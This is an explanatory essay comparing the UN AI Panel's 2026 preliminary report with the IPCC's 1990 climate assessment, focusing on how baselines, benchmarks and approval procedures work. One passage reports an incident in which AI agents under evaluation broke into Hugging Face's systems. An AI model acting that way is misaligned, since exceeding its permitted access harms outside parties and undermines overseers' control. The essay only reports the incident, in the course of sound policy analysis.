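# Baseline metrics and priority risks in the first international scientific assessment of AI

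## What a first scientific assessment of AI is for

A scientific assessment is a structured judgement, written for governments by appointed experts, of what existing research shows, how certain the findings are and where they conflict. The experts weigh published work and do no new research. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) produced the best-known example in 1990. Artificial intelligence (AI) got a comparable body in February 2026, when the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Later assessments can track change only in things that somebody measured at the start, so the choice of measurements in the early reports matters a good deal.

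The debate over AI and young workers illustrates how assessment differs from research. Economists who studied American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15%. Economists using Danish data found effects near zero on employment, hours and wages. The UN Panel then assessed this research by comparing the results. It took the gap as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions, and listed labour-market effects among the subjects on which it cannot yet reach a confident conclusion. But the gap may also come from differences in the data, and nobody can tell how much is due to the countries and how much to the studies until somebody measures both countries in the same way.

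According to its *FAQ*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. A parliament that read the Panel's findings might fund retraining or tax AI companies, and its decision would have legal force, which the findings themselves do not. An assessment is also much broader than a safety test of one product. Testers examine a single model, often before its release, to find out whether it helps a novice break into a computer network, for example, and their answer holds for that version with those safeguards. An assessment can draw on hundreds of such tests to address a question that none of them settles alone, such as whether safeguards in general are keeping up with what the models can do.

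### What makes a measurement a baseline

A baseline is a measurement against which people can judge later change. It must define the quantity measured and state a repeatable method, a date and the uncertainty. If any of these is missing, a later figure can't be reliably compared with it. Suppose one assessment gives the best AI model a score of 60% on 200 physics questions, and a later assessment gives the best model of its day 72%. Readers could conclude that AI had become better at physics only if the first score met all four requirements.

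If nobody records how a model was tested, later testers may use a different method and get a higher score from the same model. Suppose a model always solves 72 of 200 questions, solves another 96 about half the time, and never solves the remaining 32. The first testers allow one attempt at each question, so the model gets about 72 + 48 = 120 correct answers, or 60%. The later testers allow two attempts and count the better one. The model now solves about three in four of the 96 questions, so the total rises to about 72 + 72 = 144, or 72%.

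A vaguely defined quantity causes a similar problem. If "correct" first meant a right final answer and later included answers with largely right working, the 12-point difference may come from the change in marking. Without dates, readers can't calculate the rate of change. Twelve points over two years is 6 points a year, while the same change over six months is a pace of 24 points a year, and a government would plan differently for each.

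If the testers draw a fresh random sample of *n* questions from a large pool each time, the standard error of the difference between the two scores, which measures how far chance alone tends to move it, is √[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.72 × 0.28) / *n*]. With 200 questions, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points and the 95% margin is about 9 points either way, so the 12-point rise is probably real. With 50 questions, the margin is about 18 points, and the later model may be no better than the earlier one.

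### General-purpose AI, agents and benchmarks

Most of the current argument concerns general-purpose AI, which can do, or be adapted to do, many different tasks. The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, for example, can draft letters, write computer code and answer questions about symptoms. Task-specific AI does one job, such as looking for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Health workers in India have used AI to screen more than 600,000 people for that condition. A task-specific system is fairly simple to measure because its users agree on what it is for. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of jobs, so any score describes its performance only on the tasks the testers happened to choose.

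An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal using software tools, with little human oversight. A chatbot can suggest a train, whereas an agent can look up the timetable, compare fares and buy the ticket. How well an agent works depends on its tools and the websites it uses, as well as the underlying model. The UN Panel therefore concluded that evaluators have to examine the deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, rather than the model alone.

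A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The Panel opened its account of the evidence with benchmark scores, which meet some of the four requirements better than others. It reported that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The quantity and the interval are clear, but the Panel gave no margin of error and did not say how many attempts the models had or whether they could search the web. For FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it reported a rise from 19% in January 2025 to 88% "in 2026", without giving the month. Anyone who wants to repeat either comparison in 2028 will have to get the missing details from the organisations that ran the tests.

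### The UN Panel

A temporary UN advisory group proposed the Panel in 2024, and member states committed to creating it that September in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The UN General Assembly adopted the Panel's founding text, resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or institution and no UN employees. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and continue to do so if appointed.

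More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General put forward 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. Their elected co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

Their appointment on 12 February 2026 went to a vote at the request of the United States. According to the UN's account of the meeting, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote. The American representative called the Panel and its associated intergovernmental talks a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid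 instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing links to a state-owned bank and a possible conflict of interest. The account gives no reason for Paraguay's opposition or Tunisia's abstention.

The UN Panel cannot regulate anything, so the American objection mainly concerns what governments might later do with its findings. But the objection could also affect the measurements, because companies in the United States hold much of the information a baseline would need to record. By the Panel's figures, the country has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and even government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share.

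The resolution asks the Panel for one summary report a year, plus thematic briefs on particular issues when the Panel thinks them necessary. The Panel presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties, and its co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means that the Panel may describe a problem and the known ways of dealing with it but may not tell states which to adopt. At the launch in July, a reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. According to the UN's transcript, Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the work and damage the Panel's ability to supply evidence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*,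 Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones.

The line between assessment and advice is not always easy to see in practice. The Panel came close to giving advice in its preliminary report when it wrote that "proactive investment is needed" to make AI serve more languages and cultures, and when it called a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists a "promising option".

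The General Assembly limited the Panel to the non-military domain, so the Panel does not assess autonomous weapons. It reads the limit as also excluding the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where that concerns the military, but misuse by terrorists or criminals remains within scope. The Panel's baseline will therefore omit military AI, and the boundary will be hard to draw for techniques such as cyberattack that both armies and criminals use.

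The Panel first met in March 2026 and wrote its preliminary report in about six weeks, with figures that run through May. Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June, in the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), that so short a timetable ruled out a comprehensive report from the beginning. Seven working groups each took one domain:

- AI science, advances and trajectories
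- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic implications
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The co-chairs described the result as a common baseline, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. They meant a body of evidence that every government can draw on. Most of the preliminary report is a baseline only in this sense, which is looser than a dated and repeatable measurement. The Panel's claim to independence is also disputed. A critic in Tech Policy Press objected that the Panel's statements about capability rely heavily on evidence from developers and those close to them.

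The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Meanwhile, the Panel has begun to issue briefs. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) announced the first on 21 September 2026. That brief concerns an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel had earlier named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as likely subjects for other briefs. Bengio has also raised the possibility of a formal way to consult outside experts.

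The General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, a few months after the comprehensive report. A baseline needs repeat measurements, and nobody has guaranteed that this Panel will make them after that review.

### The International AI Safety Report

Another international group had already been assessing AI for two years when the UN Panel first met. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK commissioned Bengio to chair it, an interim version followed in May 2024, and the first full edition came out in January 2025 (UK government, *International AI Safety Report* notice). The Carnegie Endowment (2024) explained the project by comparison with climate change, where experience suggests that countries with different interests need a shared, science-based picture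 before they can act together. The 30 nations invited to the summit, along with the UN, the European Union and the OECD, may each nominate a representative to advise the chair (UK government, *International AI Safety Report* membership list, 2025).

The Safety Report has a narrower scope than the UN Panel. It deals with general-purpose AI, chiefly its risks and how to manage them, whereas the UN Panel must also assess opportunities and devotes a domain to uses in fields such as health and farming. The second main edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, February 2026), covers what general-purpose systems can do, what emerging risks they pose and how well the available safeguards work.

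Both assessments have a claim to be first. The Safety Report came earlier, and its publishers present it as the first comprehensive scientific review of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. In its launch press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called the preliminary report "the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI opportunities, risks and impacts". Secretary-General António Guterres described the Panel in similar words in the UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The UN claim is accurate if "global" means a standing body that the General Assembly created and appointed, with a remit beyond safety, but the preliminary report is not the first international assessment of AI.

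Although the UN Panel and the Safety Report have separate origins, Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and the Panel cites the 2026 Safety Report for several of its main points. Agreement between them should therefore not count as two independent confirmations.

### The evidence dilemma

The UN Panel took the idea of the evidence dilemma from the Safety Report. Governments must either act early on thin evidence or wait for firm evidence and risk acting too late. The speed of AI makes this dilemma worse than in most fields. The preliminary report includes an estimate that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that pace held for the twelve months between the Panel's May 2026 figures and its May 2027 report, the length would grow by a factor of about 3.3 (2^(12/7)) to 8 (2^(12/4)). An annual report could therefore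 describe systems much less capable than those in use when ministers read it.

How early a government should act depends largely on whether it can undo a mistake. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change or withdraw it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall those copies, whatever later research finds. But a rule based on a poor measurement can burden useful products without preventing any harm, and publishing weights also lets developers in poorer countries adapt models to local farming and medicine. An assessment cannot weigh these harms and benefits for a government, but it can show how strong the evidence is for each.

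Part of the purpose of a first assessment is to say where the evidence is weak. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported studies showing that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs to use biological weapons, but added that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. In its September brief, the Panel declined either to predict a severe loss of human control over AI or to treat the uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

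A baseline can shorten the wait for evidence, though it does not remove the dilemma. A trend can appear only with a second measurement, and only if the first was done properly. Some information will also be lost if nobody records it in time, because developers withdraw old models and a survey in 2030 could not reliably establish how people were using AI in 2027.

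## What the first climate assessment measured

The 1990 climate assessment is a good test of how useful a first baseline is, because researchers have had more than thirty years to check it. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988 and divided its work among three groups, to cover the science, the impacts and the possible responses. The science group published its report, *Climate Change*, in 1990. About 170 scientists from 25 countries contributed, and another 200 reviewed the draft. The science group had far more people and time than the UN Panel had for its preliminary report, and it could draw on decades of existing measurements.

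### How the scientists sorted their findings

The IPCC's *Policymakers Summary*, the short version for governments, grouped the main findings under four headings. The scientists were certain that human emissions were raising atmospheric levels of carbon dioxide, methane and other greenhouse gases. They calculated with confidence that emissions of the long-lived gases would have to fall at once by more than 60% to stop their levels rising. They predicted from climate models that the world would warm by about 0.3°C a decade if governments did little. They judged that it had already warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C over the previous hundred years.

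The measurement of past warming came last, after a prediction, because scientists can't measure the world's average temperature directly, as they can carbon dioxide in a sample of air. They had to combine readings from land stations and ships that had used different methods, with patchy coverage before the mid-nineteenth century. They also had to allow for cities that had grown up around some of the stations, an effect they put at less than 0.05°C. The warming was hard to interpret because it was about as large as the models implied, but also about as large as the climate's natural swings.

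The scientists did not attach probabilities to their ranges, as the IPCC (2007) noted when it reviewed its earlier reports. Their best estimate of future warming was 0.3°C a decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C. A reader in 1990 could not tell whether they thought the true figure had a 19-in-20 chance of falling within that range or only a 2-in-3 chance.

### The baseline figures

The most reliable part of the 1990 baseline is the gas concentrations. The table gives the main ones in parts per million (ppm), billion (ppb) or trillion (ppt) by volume. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams.

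| Gas | 1750–1800 | 1990 | Yearly rise in 1990 | Lifetime in the air (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 280 ppm | 353 ppm | 1.8 ppm (0.5%) | 50–200 |
| Methane | 0.8 ppm | 1.72 ppm | 0.015 ppm (0.9%) | 10 |
| Nitrous oxide | 288 ppb | 310 ppb | 0.8 ppb (0.25%) | 150 |
| CFC-11 | 0 | 280 ppt | 9.5 ppt (4%) | 65 |
| CFC-12 | 0 | 484 ppt | 17 ppt (4%) | 130 |

Each of these figures has a date and is in a unit that any laboratory can reproduce, although the summary table omits margins of error. Later readers could compare them directly with new measurements. For example, carbon dioxide had reached 414 ppm by 2020, a rise of 61 ppm in thirty years. That is about 2 ppm a year, slightly faster than the rate in 1990.

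The scientists knew how much of each gas was in the air much better than they knew where it came from. They could list the sources of methane, such as rice fields, cattle and coal mines, but could not say accurately how much each contributed. Two years later, the IPCC's update, *Climate Change* (1992), considerably lowered the estimate for rice fields. The 1990 methane concentration remained usable as a baseline even though the explanation for it had changed.

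The scientists judged that sea level had risen by 10 to 20 cm over the previous century. Under business as usual, they predicted a further rise of about 6 cm a decade, with a range of 3 to 10 cm, mainly because water expands as it warms and ice on land would melt. Sea level would rise by about 20 cm by 2030 and 65 cm by 2100. They also predicted that temperature under business as usual would be about 1°C above the 1990 level by 2025 and 3°C above it before 2100.

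The IPCC made none of the underlying measurements. According to *Framing, Context and Methods*, a chapter of its 2021 report, the scientists Roger Revelle and Charles Keeling set up stations in Hawaii and Antarctica in 1957–58 that have tracked carbon dioxide ever since. Naval logs recorded temperatures at sea from the mid-nineteenth century. In 1938 Guy Callendar, a British engineer, combined readings from 147 weather stations and calculated that the land had warmed by 0.3 to 0.4°C between 1880 and 1935. Recent datasets draw on more than 40,000 stations.

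Later researchers could correct the temperature readings because observers had kept the raw data. Some ships' crews had measured sea temperature in buckets of water and others at the engine's cooling intake, and the two methods give slightly different results. In the 2000s, researchers calculated the differences and adjusted the whole series. Climate scientists could also recover baselines that nobody had recorded at the time. No one sampled the air for carbon dioxide in 1750, but bubbles in polar ice preserved air from that time, and Antarctic ice gave the 1990 group a 160,000-year record.

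### From emissions to warming

A long series of measurements can show that something is changing but not why. To explain the change, climate scientists also had a physical theory, which had taken about a century to win acceptance. In 1856 Eunice Foote measured how sunlight heats carbon dioxide and argued that more of it in the air would warm the Earth. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the amount would raise temperatures by 5 to 6°C. New measurements in 1900 seemed to rule carbon dioxide out, because water vapour absorbs some of the same wavelengths. Measurements with better instruments later refuted that objection, but most scientists did not accept that carbon dioxide played a major role until the 1950s.

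By 1990 the theory allowed scientists to estimate warming from emissions in stages. They first assumed how much of each gas people would emit. They then used models of the oceans, plants and atmospheric chemistry to work out how much would stay in the air. From that amount they calculated the radiative forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre. Finally, they estimated how much the temperature would rise in response.

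The forcing calculation was the most reliable of these. Given the same emissions, the highest carbon cycle model projected almost twice as much carbon dioxide buildup by 2070 as the lowest. Clouds added another factor of two to the uncertainty in the size of the warming.

The last stage depends on climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Model estimates ranged from 1.9 to 5.2°C, with most near 4°C. The scientists kept an older range of 1.5 to 4.5°C and chose 2.5°C as their best estimate, partly because the temperature record suggested a value in the lower half of that range.

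By 1990 the extra greenhouse gases together had the same effect as a 50% rise in carbon dioxide. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same forcing, so a 50% rise counts as log₂(1.5) ≈ 0.58 of a doubling. A rough calculation then gives eventual warming of about 0.9°C at the lowest sensitivity (0.58 × 1.5) and 2.6°C at the highest (0.58 × 4.5). Because the oceans take decades or centuries to warm, the scientists estimated that only about 80% of the warming would have appeared by then in the first case and 50% in the second. This implied a rise of 0.7 to 1.3°C since the eighteenth century, but thermometers showed a rise of 0.3 to 0.6°C over the previous hundred years. Some of the warming may have come before the thermometer record, and the scientists acknowledged that natural variation or some other human influence may also have hidden part of it.

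Physics cannot predict emissions, the first stage, because they depend on what people decide to do. The IPCC used four scenarios, all with the same growth in population and economies. In Scenario A, "business as usual", countries used coal heavily, cleared tropical forests until none remained, and only partly complied with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The resulting warming was about 0.3°C a decade. In Scenario B, countries shifted towards natural gas and reversed deforestation, and the rate fell to about 0.2°C. In Scenarios C and D, they also moved to renewable and nuclear energy, in the second half of the twenty-first century for C and the first half for D, and the rate fell to roughly 0.1°C.

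The range of 0.2 to 0.5°C around Scenario A was narrower than the real uncertainty. It accounted for uncertainty about how the climate would respond to a given concentration, but not about how emissions would turn into concentrations or how warming might release more gas from soils and wetlands. The scientists replaced Scenario A with six new scenarios in their 1992 update, warned readers not to treat them as predictions, and declined to say which was most probable.

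### Global warming potential

Governments also wanted to compare one gas with another. A country that can cut either methane or carbon dioxide needs to know how many tonnes of one are worth a tonne of the other. For this purpose the 1990 assessment used an index called global warming potential (GWP). It is the warming effect of releasing one kilogram of a gas, added up over a chosen number of years, divided by the same total for one kilogram of carbon dioxide:

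GWP(*H*) = ∫₀ᴴ *F*gas(*t*) d*t* / ∫₀ᴴ *F*CO₂(*t*) d*t*

Here *F*(*t*) is the radiative forcing that remains *t* years after the release, and *H* is the time span in years. The IPCC scientists gave values for three spans:

| Gas | 20 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Methane | 63 | 21 | 9 |
| Nitrous oxide | 270 | 290 | 190 |
| HCFC-22 (a CFC substitute) | 4,100 | 1,500 | 510 |

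Methane's weight falls by a factor of seven from the first column to the last because the gas has a lifetime of only ten years. About 14% of a kilogram is left after 20 years and almost nothing after a century. If it decays at a steady rate, its total warming effect grows by only about 16% between year 20 and year 100. Much of the carbon dioxide is still in the air after a century, so its total keeps growing and the ratio of methane's total to carbon dioxide's falls. Nitrous oxide has a lifetime of about 150 years, so its weight changes much less.

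Methane's importance relative to carbon dioxide depends heavily on the time span chosen. In 1990 people emitted about 26,000 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 300 million tonnes of methane. Over 20 years, that methane has the same warming effect as 300 × 63 = 18,900 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 73% of the effect of the carbon dioxide emitted. Over 100 years the figure is 24%, and over 500 years it is 10%.

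Suppose a government can afford to cut either 1 million tonnes of methane or 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. On the 20-year scale, the methane counts as 63 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so cutting methane is better. On the 100-year scale, it counts as only 21 million tonnes, so cutting carbon dioxide is almost twice as good. People who care most about the next few decades will prefer the 20-year scale, while those who worry about sea level in later centuries will prefer a longer one. The choice depends on how much weight to give to people who live at different times, which can't be decided by physics. Any single time span also has an arbitrary cutoff. On the 100-year scale, for example, warming in year 100 counts in full but warming in year 101 doesn't count at all.

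The scientists handled this fairly well. They published all three columns, explained that a short span suits questions about near-term change and a long one suits cumulative effects, and called the values preliminary. The 1990 figures for methane included indirect effects, which arise when the gas reacts in the air and forms other greenhouse gases. The caution proved justified in 1992, when the IPCC concluded that most of its figures for indirect effects were probably badly wrong and recommended none of them. It also corrected an error in the direct figure for methane. The new 100-year value was 11, for direct effects only, with a note that the indirect effects might be just as large.

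Methane's index value fell from 21 to 11 mainly because of a change in what the index counted, though readers could have thought that methane had turned out to be half as harmful. The IPCC had also published emissions in tonnes, so analysts could recalculate the totals with the new weights. If it had published only a combined score, they could not have separated a change in emissions from a change in the formula.

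Besides GWP, the scientists considered three conditions when judging which gases governments should deal with first: whether a gas contributed a lot to the problem, whether it stayed in the air for a long time, so that early cuts would achieve more than late ones, and whether anyone knew its sources well enough to control them. Carbon dioxide met all three. Methane contributed a lot, but it stayed in the air for only a short time and its sources were only partly known.

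### How the predictions fared

The temperature prediction was too high, but not by much. David Frame and Dáithí Stone checked it at the halfway point between 1990 and 2030. The Conversation's *20 years on climate change projections have come true* explained that the best estimate had been 1.1°C for the whole period, or about 0.55°C by halfway. The actual rise was 0.35 to 0.39°C. Victoria University of Wellington's announcement of the research, *Victoria climate change*, described this as reasonable agreement, although the rise was about a third below the best estimate and roughly matched the low estimate of 0.2°C a decade. Nobody in 1990 had foreseen the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which threw cooling particles into the upper atmosphere, or the collapse of Soviet industry, or the speed of fossil-fuelled growth in Asia.

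A prediction of this kind can fail because the scientists misunderstood the climate or because people emitted different amounts from those in the scenario. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), separated the two kinds of error for 17 projections from the 1970s onwards. They compared predicted and observed temperatures in the usual way, and then compared the amount of warming for each unit of forcing:

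implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a model predicts 0.8°C of warming from 1.6 watts, and the world then warms by 0.55°C from 1.1 watts. Both cases imply 1.85°C of warming per doubling, so the model's physics was right, and its temperature prediction was far too high because the emissions it assumed were wrong.

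That is roughly what happened to the 1990 prediction. Hausfather and colleagues found that its forcing grew 55% faster than actual forcing. They scored each projection on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. The 1990 projection scored 0.63 on temperature over time and 0.86 after the correction for forcing. The uncertainty ranges are wide (0.29 to 0.87 and 0.68 to 0.99), but the improvement supports the view that the main error lay in the scenario. With the same correction, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations, up from 10. The researchers could do this test only because the earlier scientists had published their assumptions about gases as well as their projected temperatures.

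The scenario did not include the phase-out of CFCs, which the IPCC listed in 2007 among the developments that its first report had failed to foresee. Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol in London in 1990, and by early 1992 world consumption of three major CFCs was 40% below its 1986 level. A business-as-usual scenario describes what will happen if governments do little, so it would be harsh to call it a scientific mistake when a successful treaty makes it wrong. Growth in atmospheric methane had also slowed, from about 20 ppb a year in the late 1970s to perhaps 10 ppb in 1989, and scientists had no satisfactory explanation.

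Aerosols were a more serious gap. These are tiny airborne particles, and those formed from sulphur pollution reflect sunlight and cool the surface. The scientists knew this in 1990 but could not tell whether all aerosols together warmed or cooled the planet. By 1992 they estimated that sulphur particles were cooling the Northern Hemisphere by about 1 watt per square metre under clear skies, compared with 2.5 watts of heating from greenhouse gases. According to the 2007 review, the first report also missed the importance of dust and of smoke from burning vegetation. Aerosols stay in the air only briefly and vary widely from place to place, so a few stations cannot give a global figure as they can for carbon dioxide. They are still the largest source of uncertainty in estimates of total forcing.

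Sea level also rose more slowly than the best estimate of 20 cm by 2030, which would have required about 5 cm a decade. The IPCC later put the rate between 1993 and 2010 at 3.2 cm a decade, near the bottom of the 1990 range. The regional temperature predictions were reasonably accurate, although the scientists had expressed low confidence in them. Southern Europe, South Asia and the Sahel warmed within the predicted ranges, while warming in central North America and Australia was at or below the lower end.

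#### Detecting the human influence

The scientists also predicted that clear detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect in observations was unlikely "for a decade or more". Detection means showing that a change is larger than natural variation would produce, and attribution means working out how much of it each cause explains. In 1990 the warming was still too small to stand out from natural variation, and some of the patterns that models predicted, such as faster warming over land than over the sea, had not yet appeared.

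Researchers made progress by looking for these patterns, or fingerprints, instead of relying on the global average. A brightening sun would warm both the upper and lower atmosphere. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere above it, and observations eventually showed this pattern. Researchers also ran climate models with and without human influences. Runs with only natural causes could not reproduce the warming after 1970, but the average of the runs that included human causes could.

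In 1995, five years after its first report, the IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". In 2001 it attributed most of the warming of the previous fifty years to human activities. The 2007 review treated the 1990 statement that clear detection was unlikely for "a decade or more" as overtaken by the science, but whether it had been depends on what counts as clear detection. The 1995 wording was cautious, and the firmer conclusion came eleven years after the first report, which fits the 1990 estimate quite well.

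The delay matters for the evidence dilemma because IPCC scientists had warned in 1990 that by the time detection was certain, the world would be committed to considerably more warming. Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, three years before the IPCC reported a discernible human influence, and the first assessment played an important part in the negotiations. It gave governments measured concentrations, a theory of why they mattered, and a statement that the effect on temperature was not yet clear.

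### The essential climate variables

The scientists ended their 1990 summary by asking for better measurements, including continuous satellite records and a system for observing the oceans. That work fell mainly to other bodies. The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS), sponsored by WMO and three other international organisations, defines a set of essential climate variables, such as sea-surface temperature. These are the minimum observations needed to monitor the changing climate, and they cover the atmosphere, land and ocean.

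GCOS drew up the first set of Essential Climate Variables in the late 1990s, most of a decade after the first assessment, according to its *ECV Rationalization*. The list was fairly short at first and has since grown to 55 variables. GCOS's *About Essential Climate Variables* gives three criteria for including a variable: it must be critical for describing the climate and its changes, observers must be able to measure it worldwide with proven methods, and the data must be affordable. An important variable can therefore be left off the list because nobody knows how to measure it globally.

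Besides choosing the variables, GCOS experts specify how finely observers should measure each one in space and time, how quickly the data must arrive and how much uncertainty is acceptable, as WMO's *Call for Review of Essential Climate Variable* explains. Many observation networks have organised themselves around the list of variables. Laboratories that follow the same specification can combine their results much more easily than if each had designed its own measurement.

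### What AI has and lacks by comparison

AI assessors can run controlled experiments, which is a large advantage over climate scientists. Climate scientists have only one Earth and cannot run such experiments on it. A tester can ask an AI model the same question a thousand times, then change one safeguard and repeat the test. Researchers can give an AI tool to a random half of a group of workers and compare the two halves. If the developer keeps a copy of an old model, testers can return to it years later with a new method, as climate scientists do with old ice.

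But AI has no agreed unit of measurement. A part per million of carbon dioxide means the same thing in Hawaii and Antarctica, whereas a score on Humanity's Last Exam is a share of one set of questions and can't be converted into a score on FrontierMath at a fixed rate. Researchers have built scales that combine many benchmarks, but these measure capability, not harm. Global warming potential (GWP) worked because every greenhouse gas affects the Earth's energy balance, so scientists could put them all on one scale once they had chosen a time span. Fraud, job losses and a biological attack share no such effect. An index that combined them would need a value judgment about how to weigh each harm against every other, and a government that disagreed with any of those judgments would have good reason to reject the total.

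The available data on AI also cover a short period. The UN Panel's figures for Humanity's Last Exam span 16 months, whereas climate scientists in 1990 had 32 years of direct carbon dioxide measurements and about 130 years of global temperatures. They could also use polar ice to study the climate before those measurements began. No similar record exists for most of what matters about AI, such as how teenagers used chatbots in 2024 or how often office workers accepted chatbots' mistakes.

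A harder problem is that no physical law connects the inputs of AI to its harms. Analysts can count chips and estimate how much computing power went into a model, but they can't calculate from those figures how many people will lose money to AI-written scams. That number depends on what the model can do, who uses it, what safeguards the developer added and how well banks spot fraud. Assessors can still state their assumptions, which is what made the 1990 predictions testable. If they forecast more fraud, they can record how much use of AI and what level of safeguards they assumed, so that later readers can tell whether they misjudged the technology or how people would behave.

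Finally, AI changes much faster than the atmosphere. At its 1990 rate of 0.5% a year, carbon dioxide would take about 140 years to double, whereas the length of the software tasks in the UN Panel's estimate doubles within months. For the IPCC's second assessment in the mid-1990s, scientists could measure the same gases with the same instruments, but an AI test that is hard enough for one annual report may be too easy by the next.

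## How climate reports are approved, and what the UN Panel does instead

The IPCC is an organisation of governments, although scientists write its reports. Its 195 member states elect the scientists who lead each assessment, agree what it will cover and approve its summary. Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025) describe these procedures in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, a study of what a planned panel on drug-resistant infections could learn from the IPCC. The governments that created the UN Panel wanted annual reports from independent experts, and they gave it almost none of these procedures.

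### From outline to approved summary

The IPCC has three working groups. Working Group I assesses the physical science and produced the 1990 figures on greenhouse gases and warming. Working Group II assesses the effects of climate change and how people can adapt to them, and Working Group III assesses ways of limiting it. A full round of reports takes about six to seven years, and governments can ask for special reports on narrower subjects in between.

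Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), a report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to go ahead, and agree the scope, timetable and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the scientists who lead the working group choose among the nominees, looking for a range of views, regions and experience. Each chapter should have at least one author from a developing country. Hicks and Ward counted more than 600 contributing authors for the Working Group I report of 2013, besides 209 lead authors and 50 review editors, who came from 39 countries.

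IPCC authors work mainly from peer-reviewed research and must point out competing views that have significant scientific support. Outside experts review the first draft for at least six weeks, and normally for eight. Governments and experts review the second draft for at least eight weeks, and governments then comment on the policymakers' summary. After the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies.

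Finally, government delegates go through the summary line by line until they agree on the wording, which the IPCC calls "approval". Governments only "accept" the much longer chapters behind the summary, meaning that they consider the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced but haven't discussed each line.

The authors attend the approval session and judge whether each change a delegate proposes is consistent with the full report. Hannah Hughes, a political scientist who has studied the IPCC since 2008, writes in *The Politics of Approval* that this limits how delegates can change the text but does not always stop sentences from becoming vaguer or being cut.

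In 1990 delegates from 35 countries approved the science summary at a three-day meeting that observers described as collegial. A later meeting, to approve an overview of all three groups' work, nearly broke down. The American delegation wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, the Soviet delegation wanted the text to mention possible benefits to agriculture, and the Brazilian delegation brought a new study that disputed the account of tropical deforestation. The meeting ended at four in the morning, a day late, after most of the delegates had gathered at the front of the hall and shouted at each other. They seem to have reached agreement only by combining long extracts from the science summary with the less contentious conclusions of the other two groups.

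### The 1992 supplement

The IPCC could also work quickly when it had a narrow task. In December 1990, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a climate treaty. In March 1991, the IPCC decided to update parts of its first assessment for the negotiators. Working Group I approved its supplement ten months later, in January 1992, and governments adopted the treaty that May.

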